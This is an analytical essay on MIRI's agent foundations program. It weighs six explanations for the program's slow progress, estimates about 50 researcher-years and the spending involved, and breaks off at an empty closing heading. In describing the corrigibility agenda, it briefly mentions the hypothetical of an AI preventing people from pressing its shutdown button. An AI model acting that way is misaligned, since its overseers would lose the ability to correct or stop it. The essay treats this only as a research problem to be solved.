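# MIRI's agent foundations program as evidence on what talented theorists alone can achieve

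## What was MIRI's agent foundations program?

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they should reason and decide. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People and chess programs are agents, and an artificial intelligence far more capable than its makers, the case that worried people, would be one too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took up this research full time in 2013 and kept a team on it until 2024. Its staff wanted the theory to help with alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

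### Why theory first

Engineers usually make software safe by building it, testing it and fixing what breaks. MIRI's researchers thought this would not be enough for a system smarter than the people testing it. MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), illustrates the worry with an experiment in circuit design. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search program modeled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that trick on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A test therefore shows how a system behaves in the test environment, and programmers need some account of why it should go on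 behaving well outside it.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted such an account to state exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and to explain why this particular system solves it. They argued that the problem can be stated exactly in advance, although the explanation has to wait until the system exists, and they used chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine. His reason was that each step in a calculating engine follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to search, but computer chess uses the concepts of the tree and the backtracking search, and without them it would be hard to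 justify trusting any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

MIRI's researchers did not want to wait for ordinary AI research to supply the theory. They accepted that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they feared that poorly understood methods might be good enough to produce a superintelligent system without anyone being able to align it. One early reader, commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a forum post about the document, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines were built. The reader thought that safety and capability would have to evolve together, and that even a primitive prototype is a great help in thinking about safety.

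### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, an older name for alignment. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed MIRI at length in 2016, credits the institute with writing about the problem publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying it much attention.

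For most of the following decade the institute mainly wrote and built a community. It ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. From 2008, according to *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the organization, much of its energy, and Yudkowsky's in particular, went into LessWrong, a website about rational thinking, partly to attract smart and committed researchers. In late 2012 it spun off the Center for Applied Rationality to continue the rationality work. It sold the Summit that December, along with its old name, and became MIRI in January 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, with making the organization more professional and moving it from outreach to research.

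The change in early 2013 was large. MIRI's *2013 in Review* says that MIRI did roughly as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all past years combined, which also shows how little it had done before. A MIRI participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* said that MIRI made the switch because nobody else was going to make the technical progress and because some insights into strategy would come only from doing the research.

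The method was to clarify a philosophical problem until it became a mathematical one. MIRI (2013) listed precedents, including Kolmogorov on complexity, Shannon on information, and von Neumann and Morgenstern on rational choice. These are among the most celebrated theorists of the twentieth century, so MIRI was setting its researchers a high standard from the start.

MIRI held workshops, which produced research and brought in candidates, and it soon met people who thought the subject important and wanted to know what they and their students could do. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI promised them a technical agenda. The agenda came out that December, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each major problem area. MIRI adopted the name "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish this agenda from a second one on machine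 learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) allots about half of the researchers' time to each. In 2017 MIRI began another, mostly private line of research, which its leaders said in 2020 had largely failed.

### What was on the agenda

Soares and Fallenstein limited themselves to alignment problems on which they thought people could make progress immediately, which few others were studying, and which bore on aligned systems more than on intelligent systems in general. They also wanted problems that nobody could safely leave for a later AI to solve. The program's slow progress was therefore on problems that Soares and Fallenstein had chosen partly for their tractability, though they had warned that it was less clear whether anyone could solve them fully.

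Four of the six topics fell under highly reliable agent design. One of these, realistic world-models, covers how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of, and how it can find the things it cares about in its own description of that world. For example, an agent's makers might give it the goal of making as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent's best physics turns out to be quantum mechanics, it has to work out what in that description corresponds to atoms.

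Decision theory, the next topic, starts from an awkward fact about deterministic agents, which is that each will take exactly one action. To choose well it must still ask what would happen if it took another. The standard hard case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Let an agent play against an exact copy of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, even though the copy is bound to make the same move as the original. A satisfactory theory would have to respect that logical link, and nobody knew how to write it down in general. (What if the opponent runs the same procedure in another programming language, or matches it only 98 percent of the time?)

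Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic determines but that nobody has yet computed or proved. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will fall into. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of what it believes.

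Vingean reflection is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict an agent smarter than they are. A system that improves itself or builds a successor has to trust the result without being able to work out all its actions in advance. Ideally, it would argue that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's is therefore sound too. But results in logic going back to Kurt Gödel show that a formal system strong enough for this purpose is inconsistent if it asserts its own soundness.

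The two remaining topics were corrigibility and value learning. A corrigible system lets its makers correct it or switch it off. The toy problem was to design an agent that stops when someone presses a shutdown button but has no reason to press the button itself or to prevent others from pressing it. Value learning means learning human goals from examples. A system trained on data that labels happy people as good might wrongly infer that its makers want simple animatronic figures that mimic happiness.

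### Deconfusion

Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained in a 2018 update that the aim was to clear up confusions around ideas such as "alignment" so that later developers could see the problem clearly. He called this work deconfusion, which meant getting to the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." An engineer would not have learned how to build an aligned AI from a full solution to any of the program's problems, and MIRI did not claim otherwise.

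His example is infinity. At ten years old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which would seem to make eight equal zero. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor gave people a firmer way to reason about infinity by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If one adds eight items to the front of an endless list, the longer list still pairs off perfectly with the original, so the two are the same size. But taking one endless collection away from another may leave nothing, eight items, or another endless collection. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, so it can't be cancelled from both sides.

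By twenty, Soares had learned these ideas and was no longer confused, though he notes that he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor. Once someone has found the right concepts, other people can learn them fairly easily. MIRI had taken on the harder task of finding them. Its success would also be hard for outsiders to see. Soares conceded that, for the time being, the case that a result had reduced confusion rested mostly on abstract argument, with little demonstration.

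### An agent inside its own world

By 2018 MIRI's researchers had grouped most of the agenda under embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, smaller than it, and able to reason about themselves. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

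There is already a good theory for Alexei, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI covers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives a program of length *n* bits the weight 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. It drops the programs that conflict with what it has observed and picks the actions with the highest expected reward over those that remain. No computer can run AIXI, and the agent has to be far bigger than any world it models.

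Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and any model she does hold is part of it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difficulty to mapping the final route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. Any map the mapmaker draws will be false, however carefully it is drawn. An agent whose beliefs affect what it and its neighbors do can be in the same position.

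Most of the 2014 topics reappear in this framework. Decision theory remains a topic, logical uncertainty becomes part of the problem of world-models, and Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning fall under "robust delegation," the problem of handing one's goals to a more capable successor. The 2014 list had no separate topic for subsystem alignment, the problem of stopping parts of an agent from working toward goals of their own.

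### Three eras and a question

Scott Garrabrant, the mathematician who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, divides MIRI's agent foundations work into three eras. Yudkowsky led the first, from 2001 to 2013. Benya Fallenstein, co-author of the 2014 agenda, led the second, from 2014 to 2016, and Garrabrant has led the third, which began in 2017. The people involved changed almost completely at each transition. The emphasis also moved, from agents reasoning about themselves in 2014 to agents embedded in their world, and later to abstraction. But Garrabrant thinks all three groups were aiming at roughly the same thing, a general understanding of agency, and converged on it because it is a natural subject. For nearly all of Yudkowsky's era, the longest of the completed ones, the institute was not doing technical research full time.

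MIRI's own leaders eventually judged the program's progress too slow. Some people take this as a sign that even gifted researchers today are less able than the problem requires. Yudkowsky and Soares now favor enhancing human intelligence first and leaving alignment to the more capable people who result. But there are other possible explanations. The problems may be so hard that almost anyone would make slow progress. Too few people may have worked on them, for too short a time. The researchers may have lacked experiments and working systems they could use to find out when a theory was wrong or useless. Or MIRI may have held itself back by recruiting from a narrow circle and working apart from the wider field.

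## What can one slow research program prove?

Even if MIRI gave gifted people years to work on the theory of alignment and got much less than it needed, it doesn't follow that the problem is beyond people like them. Any of several other causes could have produced the same slow progress.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) warns CIA analysts that evidence that fits every hypothesis they are considering can't help them choose among them, though it may look like support for the one they already favor. He compares such evidence to a fever, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but doesn't help much in identifying the illness. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he recommends listing all the reasonable explanations first and then asking, for each piece of evidence, how likely it would be if each explanation were true.

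### Six explanations

For MIRI's slow progress, the list is:

1. The problem is very hard for anyone. Even the ablest people alive, with plenty of money and good management, would have moved slowly.
2. MIRI spent too few researcher-years on it. (A researcher-year is one researcher working full time for one year.)
3. The work lacked empirical feedback, meaning results from experiments or working systems that can show a theory to be wrong or useless.
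4. The work aimed at the wrong targets, so that even good answers would have done little for alignment.
5. The institution recruited and worked badly.
6. The researchers, though gifted, were below the ability required. This is the ability explanation.

Several explanations for the program's slow progress can be true at once, and some reinforce each other. A harder problem needs more people, more years, better tests and more talent. Fast feedback can partly make up for a lack of talent, since a researcher who learns of a mistake within a week doesn't need the insight to foresee it. Without feedback, a team can also pursue the wrong target for years. For instance, MIRI studied self-improving agents largely by asking how one proof system could trust another. Someone who wanted to understand all kinds of agents, including bacteria, might have treated the same question as a model of evolution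 and checked the answers against real organisms.

The ability explanation is especially hard to distinguish from the difficulty of the problem, because whether someone is able enough depends on the task. The difference is that replacing MIRI's team with the best mathematicians alive would have changed a lot if ability was the main obstacle, but little if the problem is very hard for anyone. Those who favor human enhancement can accept that the problem is too hard for everyone now living, but their case still depends on progress rising steeply with ability somewhere above the present human range.

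### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows that slow progress alone does little to settle which explanation is right. The rule multiplies the probability of each explanation before seeing the evidence by the chance of that evidence if the explanation is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. The example below uses illustrative numbers. It treats each of the six explanations as a possible main cause, so only one can be true, and adds a seventh possibility, that the problem was tractable for this team but the team was unlucky.

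| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of slow progress if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable for this team | 40% | 20% | 13.0% |
| Very hard for anyone | 10% | 95% | 15.4% |
| Too few researcher-years | 10% | 90% | 14.6% |
| No empirical feedback | 10% | 90% | 14.6% |
| Wrong targets | 10% | 90% | 14.6% |
| Bad recruiting and working | 10% | 80% | 13.0% |
| Not able enough | 10% | 90% | 14.6% |

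The ability explanation, for example, starts at 0.10, and multiplying by 0.90 gives 0.09. The seven products add up to 0.615, and 0.09 is 14.6 percent of that. Slow progress has cut the probability of "tractable for this team" from 40 percent to 13 percent. The other six explanations have become more likely together, and the ability explanation is exactly as likely relative to too little effort as it was at the start.

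Now suppose someone considers only two possibilities, that the problem was tractable for the team or that the team was not able enough. With the same starting ratio of four to one, the probability of the ability explanation rises from 20 percent to 53 percent. Nearly all of this apparently strong confirmation comes from leaving out the other five rows.

A defender of the ability explanation could reply that the six explanations should not start out equally likely, because the history of mathematics may suggest that only extraordinary people solve problems of this kind. That is a fair reply, and it would keep the ability explanation ahead after the update. But the lead would then come from the history of mathematics, and MIRI's slow progress would add almost nothing to it.

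How much MIRI's slow progress shows about the difficulty of alignment depends on how likely MIRI was to make slow progress on a problem of ordinary difficulty. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who agrees with Yudkowsky about much of the danger, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. If so, its failure on alignment is little evidence of how hard alignment is. For example, Christiano considers MIRI's unsuccessful search for a formula for corrigibility to be weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He concludes that nobody really knows how hard alignment is, and that it may well be very hard.

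However, Soares and Fallenstein picked their problems partly because they looked approachable, so slow progress on them should be somewhat more surprising than slow progress on alignment as a whole. Christiano points out that people took up alignment because it matters, without making sure it could be solved. Still, a mistaken guess about which problems were approachable is as consistent with choosing the wrong targets as with great difficulty.

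### Observations that would separate them

Evidence is more useful when it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a group as talented as MIRI's had working systems to test its ideas on. Its chance of making rapid progress on the same problems might be 60 percent if missing feedback was the obstacle and 5 percent if ability was. (These figures are illustrative too.) The two explanations were equally likely after the first update, so seeing rapid progress would make the feedback explanation twelve times as likely as the ability explanation.

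The next table shows roughly what each explanation predicts for six observations. Each row changes one thing and keeps the rest as it was at MIRI.

| Observation | Very hard for anyone | Too few researcher-years | No feedback | Wrong targets | Bad recruiting and working | Not able enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar talent gets far more feedback | Still slow | Still slow | Much faster | Early signs that the targets are wrong | Still slow | Still slow |
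| Many more people of similar talent join | Slightly faster | Much faster | Still slow | More answers, little use for alignment | Little gain under the same management | Still slow |
| Outsiders of similar talent attack the same problems elsewhere | Still slow | Still slow | Still slow | Still little use for alignment | Faster | Still slow |
| A much more able newcomer joins | Still slow | Slightly faster | Still slow | Answers that help alignment little | Little gain | Sudden progress |
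| Similar talent tries different questions | Still slow | Still slow | Still slow | Much faster | Still slow | Still slow |
| The same team takes on ordinary problems in an established field | Normal progress | Slow if the field relies on larger teams | Normal progress | Normal progress | Slow | Normal progress |

In his remark about routine research, Christiano predicts slow progress for the test in the last row. That result would point toward too little effort or a badly run institution, but nobody has run the test.

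The newcomer row comes closest to a direct test of ability, and people have talked about it for years. In 2022 P., a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, proposed emailing Terence Tao, one of the most accomplished living mathematicians, to ask him to work on alignment. P. knew of no one who had tried. P. quoted Yudkowsky as saying that MIRI would gladly pay Tao if he wanted the job, but that advisers always told him people at that level cannot be paid to work on problems that don't interest them. One commenter disagreed, citing a leading mathematician who had left a university post for a hedge fund and Fields medalists whom Huawei had recruited. P. later added that someone with a better chance of success would soon contact Tao, but this plan is not evidence of what Tao would have achieved.

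An eminent outsider, Scott Aaronson, did arrive that year. Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing and on how much computation problems require, spent time at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed one of his projects there, a way of watermarking text so that people can tell a language model wrote it. This was a different kind of problem from the ones on MIRI's agenda, and Aaronson had a general reason for choosing differently. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) argues that a science usually needs something external to show researchers when they are wrong, either data or a clear mathematical theory. He thought alignment had had neither until very recently, and he advised starting wherever progress is possible.

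Aaronson therefore changed the targets, the feedback and the institution at once, so his case can't isolate the effect of ability, whatever he achieved. His judgment gives some support to the feedback explanation, though it is an expert's opinion about the field and he had not tried MIRI's problems and failed. More recently, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson was recruiting theorists and asking other people to send in problems for them, which suggests that good problems were in short supply, as well as good people.

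AI systems may soon be able newcomers to MIRI's old problems. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), complains that even a rumor of someone working on an open mathematical problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to finish it. If someone directed that kind of effort at MIRI's problems, a sudden solution would be hard to interpret, because the AI systems would bring both more skill and the equivalent of many more researcher-years. Continued failure would be more informative, since it would count against both a lack of skill and a lack of researcher-years as explanations. This test would only work for problems that had already been stated exactly, and finding the exact statement was much of what MIRI was trying to do.

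### One case without a control group

Nobody ran a second MIRI with the same people and better feedback, or with the same working methods and more able people. The closest comparison is between Garrabrant's three eras. The people changed almost completely from one era to the next, which makes it harder to blame the slow progress on a few individuals. But the new people joined the same organization and mostly worked without systems they could test their theories on, so the turnover barely changes how likely the other explanations are.

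There is also no agreed measure of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that unsuccessful effort sets a minimum on a problem's difficulty only if people would have recognized success. It's not obvious that they would when the goal is deconfusion. He adds that one part of a research question may account for nearly all the difficulty, so solving five parts out of six could be most of the work or very little of it.

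Some have tried to judge how hard alignment is by comparing the amounts of work that other problems have taken. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a forum essay, estimates that it took 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years to make steam engines reasonably safe. It puts the work so far at 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years for P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The essay's author got these rough estimates from AI chatbots. Engineers made steam engines safe through two centuries of mostly patient labor, while P versus NP is still open and may need a new idea. Even exact estimates would not show which of these two kinds of problem alignment is.

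Most of MIRI's work after 2017 was secret by default, and MIRI (2020) warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. An outsider who sees few results from those years can't tell whether the researchers found little or just didn't publish what they found. The main evidence on this question is the leaders' own disappointment, and Soares was unsure what had caused the failure.

### Too slow, or impossible?

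MIRI's leaders gave up on their main private project partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) might arrive. According to MIRI, many on the staff still had some hope in the underlying theory. A project can be worth abandoning for lack of time even if another thirty years would have finished it.

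Cotton-Barratt's simple model of research makes the difference clearer. Each problem takes some unknown amount of effort, and people solve it completely once they have put in that much, and not before. When nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, he suggests treating each doubling of effort as equally likely to bring success. If *x* is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and *y* is the most that could plausibly be needed, the chance of success after *z* effort is log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

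If *x* is 1 researcher-year and *y* is 10,000, both illustrative, the chance of success within 100 researcher-years is one half. If a team spends 100 researcher-years and fails, the median estimate of the difficulty rises from 100 researcher-years to 1,000, but the chance that another 100 would solve the problem is about 15 percent. If we also start with a 10 percent chance that no amount of work would succeed, the same failure raises that chance only to about 18 percent.

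Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *AGI Ruin*, his long list of reasons to expect disaster. He writes that the list is about what people are not on course to solve in time, and that he is not claiming these problems are impossible to solve in principle. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky doesn't always keep to this and often goes from doubting that a problem has an easy solution to doubting that anyone can solve it.

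The ability explanation also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that MIRI's researchers were not able enough to finish before the deadline, so more researchers or a later deadline might do as much good as human enhancement. The strong version is that no number of people like them could ever have finished, so hiring more of them would not help.

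## How much work was actually done?

MIRI's agent foundations program comes to roughly 50 researcher-years, or about four people working for twelve or thirteen years. That is less than one might expect from the institute's age and funding. MIRI was more than twenty years old when its agent foundations team left in 2024, and it had plenty of money in its later years. But for about half of its existence it mostly did other work, and when it had the most money, it spent most of it on other things.

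### Counting the researchers

In an online discussion in late 2021, Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, or about 40 researcher-years. He counted only people whose work was public enough for outsiders to judge their progress. MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of June 2024. Another two and a half years with four researchers brings the total to about 50 researcher-years.

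MIRI's annual reviews offer a check on this figure. According to MIRI, the organization consisted of Yudkowsky alone from 2000 to 2004, doing early research on Friendly AI. He continued some research during the outreach years that followed, working out a decision theory around 2005 and spending part of his time until 2009 on agents with stable goals, sometimes with Marcello Herreshoff. Muehlhauser, the executive director, judged that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those years, counting unpublished work, than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. But the research was mostly one person's work, and at the end of 2013 four of MIRI's five full-time staff worked in operations.

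The five workshops of 2013 added at most 79 weeks of one person's work, or about a year and a half, although 35 researchers attended at least one. Four of the workshops lasted only a week. The April workshop lasted three weeks, but just 5 of its 12 participants stayed throughout, so the actual total was lower.

After that the team grew slowly. MIRI (2014) announced four new researchers that March, but only two were for Friendly AI research. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares joined in April 2014 and Patrick LaVictoire in March 2015, bringing the number of full-time technical researchers to four. The team reached six by the end of 2015, but MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) shows that three of the six had arrived only in August, September and December, and that Soares had moved to a role outside research. Half the team turned to machine learning in mid-2016.

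From 2017 on, the size of MIRI's whole research staff is a poor guide to the size of its agent foundations team. MIRI (2019) expected to have 20 research staff by February 2020, after a hiring drive aimed mostly at software engineers for the newer, private research. MIRI (2018) was also hiring for agent foundations, "though at a much slower pace." In 2021 and 2022 the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. Garrabrant mentioned three colleagues he had been practicing working with, which suggests a core of four. A few research associates, contractors and interns also contributed.

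The table turns these records into a rough estimate.

| Period | Who worked on agent foundations | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | Yudkowsky for part of his time, with occasional collaborators | 3–8 |
| 2013 | One staff researcher, plus workshop participants | 1.5–3 |
| 2014 | Yudkowsky, with Fallenstein and Soares from April | 2–3 |
| 2015 | A team growing from three to six | 3.5–4.5 |
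| 2016 | Six people, with half moving to machine learning in mid-year | 4–5.5 |
| 2017 to June 2024 | Three to six people | 22.5–45 |
| Total | | 36.5–69 |

A fair range is therefore 35 to 70 researcher-years, and 50 is a reasonable single figure. For the decade Garrabrant had in mind, the middle of these ranges gives about 36, close to his 40. The last few months probably contributed little. Team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that discussions about the team's future took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024.

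The estimate leaves out people who worked on the same problems elsewhere. Much of the progress on one family of decision theories came from a mailing list that grew out of a 2010 workshop, mostly through people who were not on MIRI's staff. MIRI also set up local MIRIx groups so that mathematicians and computer scientists could study its agenda. By early 2015 about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop, but nobody recorded their hours.

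Garrabrant's count also leaves out MIRI's newer, private research. MIRI had about 11 research staff at the end of 2017, 14 a year later and 20 by early 2020. Subtracting three to six people for agent foundations leaves roughly 30 to 40 researcher-years from 2018 through 2020, though some of the remaining staff were working on other projects of their own. MIRI may therefore have put nearly as much labor into its newer research in those three years as Garrabrant counted for agent foundations in ten.

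### What the money bought

MIRI was a small organization until 2017. It raised $1.24 million in contributions in 2014. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, and $1.73 million in 2016, according to MIRI (2017). Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 but decided against giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

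Then the budget grew quickly. MIRI spent $2.1 million in 2017, just over $3.75 million in 2018 (MIRI's *2018 in review*, 2019) and around $6 million in 2019. In December 2020 it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI (2024) later reported that its annual spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. It projected $5.6 million for 2024, though Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Annual Cash Burn* gives $6.5 million, citing a tax filing. In total, MIRI spent somewhere between $42 million and $47 million from 2015 to mid-2024.

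Much of this growth had little to do with agent foundations. In 2018, for example, MIRI spent about $300,000 on securing, renovating and furnishing a new office and about $170,000 on interns. It also ran eight workshops to introduce computer scientists and programmers to AI risk.

In 2015, when nearly all of MIRI's research was agent foundations, its $1.65 million paid for about four researcher-years, or roughly $400,000 each, including operations, outreach and all other expenses. The rate was nearly the same in 2020, when MIRI had about 20 research staff and spent at most $7.7 million. At that rate, the 30 to 55 agent foundations researcher-years since 2015 would have cost $12 million to $22 million, between a quarter and a half of the total. Pay alone was a much smaller share. MIRI's chief operating officer agreed with an estimate of about $142,000 in compensation per employee for 2020,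 so four average employees would have cost about $570,000, less than a tenth of that year's spending.

Money stopped being the main limit on hiring around 2017. At the end of that year, MIRI said it could scale up quickly if it found suitable people. Open Philanthropy was then aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, and in 2020 it recommended a grant of $7,703,750. The program was well funded for about its last seven years but still had only around four people.

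### Was MIRI aiming at the right thing?

Garrabrant gave his figure of four researchers while arguing with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, about how much to learn from MIRI's slow progress. Wentworth had published a research plan that began by clearing up basic confusions about agency, and he gave it a better than even chance of working in time. Readers wondered why he expected to succeed where MIRI had struggled.

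Wentworth thought MIRI had asked the wrong questions. In his view, its researchers had mostly asked how to build an AI with certain useful properties, such as goals that stay the same when the AI modifies itself. He wanted to know what all agents have in common, including people, bacteria, markets and machine learning systems. He thought nobody trying to understand how an *E. coli* bacterium makes decisions would start, as MIRI did, with imaginary agents that choose actions by proving theorems about those actions.

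Wentworth went through MIRI's best-known work to make the point. Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality was mostly about helping people think better. Logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, would probably apply to a bacterium, but he expected it to add little of interest there beyond what older theorems already showed. *Embedded Agency* came closest to a general theory, but Garrabrant had started from MIRI's existing problems and looked for what connected them, rather than starting from all the kinds of agents he could think of.

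Wentworth concluded that slow progress on this work was not strong evidence that the field is very difficult. He said he had found that the problems became tractable when he aimed directly at a general theory. But he also called MIRI the best organization at this kind of work and thought much of what it had produced was brilliant.

Garrabrant disagreed about the aim. He thought MIRI, or at least a significant part of it, had sought a general theory in all three eras. Its researchers used agents that prove theorems because those were the ones they could say something definite about. Someone interested only in realistic AI designs would have rejected them as too artificial. He also thought the papers made the work look more focused on AI than it was, and believed *Embedded Agency* had not mentioned AI at all before editing. But he allowed that MIRI might have concentrated on agents that reason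 about themselves, a narrower class than Wentworth's.

Garrabrant then said that Wentworth should update on MIRI's lack of progress at least as much as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's own aim for half as long. He added that this was not a very large update, because the team had averaged only about four people. He thought it plausible that the problem would get significantly more attention in the next decade, even after adjusting for the quality of the researchers. Wentworth replied that all of this sounded right.

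Garrabrant's discount halves the 40 researcher-years to 20. Under Cotton-Barratt's model, with the same illustrative limits of 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, that lowers the chance of solving a problem from 40 percent to 33 percent. Failure was not very surprising to begin with, and the discount makes it only slightly less so. The uncertainty in the staff count also matters little, because going from 35 researcher-years to 70 raises the chance of success only from 39 percent to 46 percent.

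The wrong-target explanation has two weaknesses. Garrabrant knew his own motives, but he was reconstructing those of the earlier teams, and he admitted that Fallenstein's era was the hardest to defend. The explanation also doesn't fully account for MIRI's trouble answering its own questions, since a team with the wrong targets might still get answers and then find them of little use.

Wentworth thought a general theory would be easier to find than solutions to MIRI's problems, because researchers could check it against data from biology, economics and machine learning. He also thought that any solution to MIRI's problems would have to include much of the general theory, while the general theory might not require solving those problems. Garrabrant agreed with the second point. If they are right, MIRI may have been working on hard problems before the easier ones they depended on. This version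 of the wrong-target explanation is plausible, but much of the case for it rests on a lack of feedback, since the general theory is supposed to be easier partly because people can test it.

Wentworth's own program partly tests the wrong-target explanation. Rapid progress would support it, and slow progress would weaken it. In 2021 he expected that within about five years the field would have a general roadmap and a set of tools, or that he would at least have a workable approach of his own. He based this confidence on his own experience, which outsiders could not easily check.

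In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers raised a different worry, that work on MIRI's targets was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within twenty years. A broader theory of agents would not by itself answer that objection, because someone would still have to connect the theory to deep learning systems.

### Fifty researcher-years beside a large proof

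The classification of finite simple groups shows how much labor a large mathematical project can take. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, a little like prime numbers in arithmetic, and the classification is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers, most of them published between 1955 and 2004. If each contributor spent the equivalent of five to ten full-time years on it (an assumption, since no one recorded the hours), the proof took 500 to 1,000 researcher-years. By that estimate, MIRI's whole program took 5 to 10 percent as much work.

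This is an extreme case, and many important theorems have needed far less labor. The group theorists also knew what a finite simple group was, could divide the proof into cases, and could tell when a case was finished, whereas MIRI's researchers were still looking for the right definitions. For that kind of problem, fifty researcher-years might be far too few, or one person might find the right idea in an afternoon. The comparison does show that MIRI's effort was not large by the standards of mathematics.

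### Better people, or more time?

A researcher-year from one person can be worth many from another, as the classification also shows. Daniel Gorenstein, who drew up a plan for completing the proof in 1972, projected that it would take thirty years. He later credited a single newcomer, Michael Aschbacher, with shortening that to about ten. Counting Aschbacher as one researcher among a hundred would badly understate his contribution.

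Garrabrant found it hard to say how to adjust for quality. Adjusting also makes it harder to compare explanations. If we count each of MIRI's researcher-years as only a fifth of a year because the researchers were less able than Aschbacher, we have already assumed the ability explanation, and a lack of ability will look like a lack of effort. It is better to leave the researcher-years unadjusted and consider ability separately.

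Some research also needs serial time, meaning years that have to come one after another, which extra people can't replace. Suppose a theory needs ten ideas, each of which makes sense only after the one before and takes about a year to find and absorb. Four people could finish it in twelve years, but fifty people could not finish it in one.

MIRI's plans suggest that its leaders expected, to some extent, diminishing returns from enlarging the agent foundations team. Before 2017 they planned to stop growing at 13 to 17 research staff. They later said that the new engineering-heavy work benefited "a lot more from a larger team" and needed skills that were much easier to hire for. If they were right, doubling the agent foundations team would have brought less than twice the progress, even with equally talented recruits.

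MIRI's effort looks less small when measured in serial time. It included more than eleven years of full-time research, about seven and a half of them in Garrabrant's era. The turnover between eras must have used up some of that time, as new people learned the problems and changed the approach. But they also built on earlier work, as Garrabrant did when he based *Embedded Agency* largely on what Fallenstein's team had left behind.

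## What did logical induction achieve?

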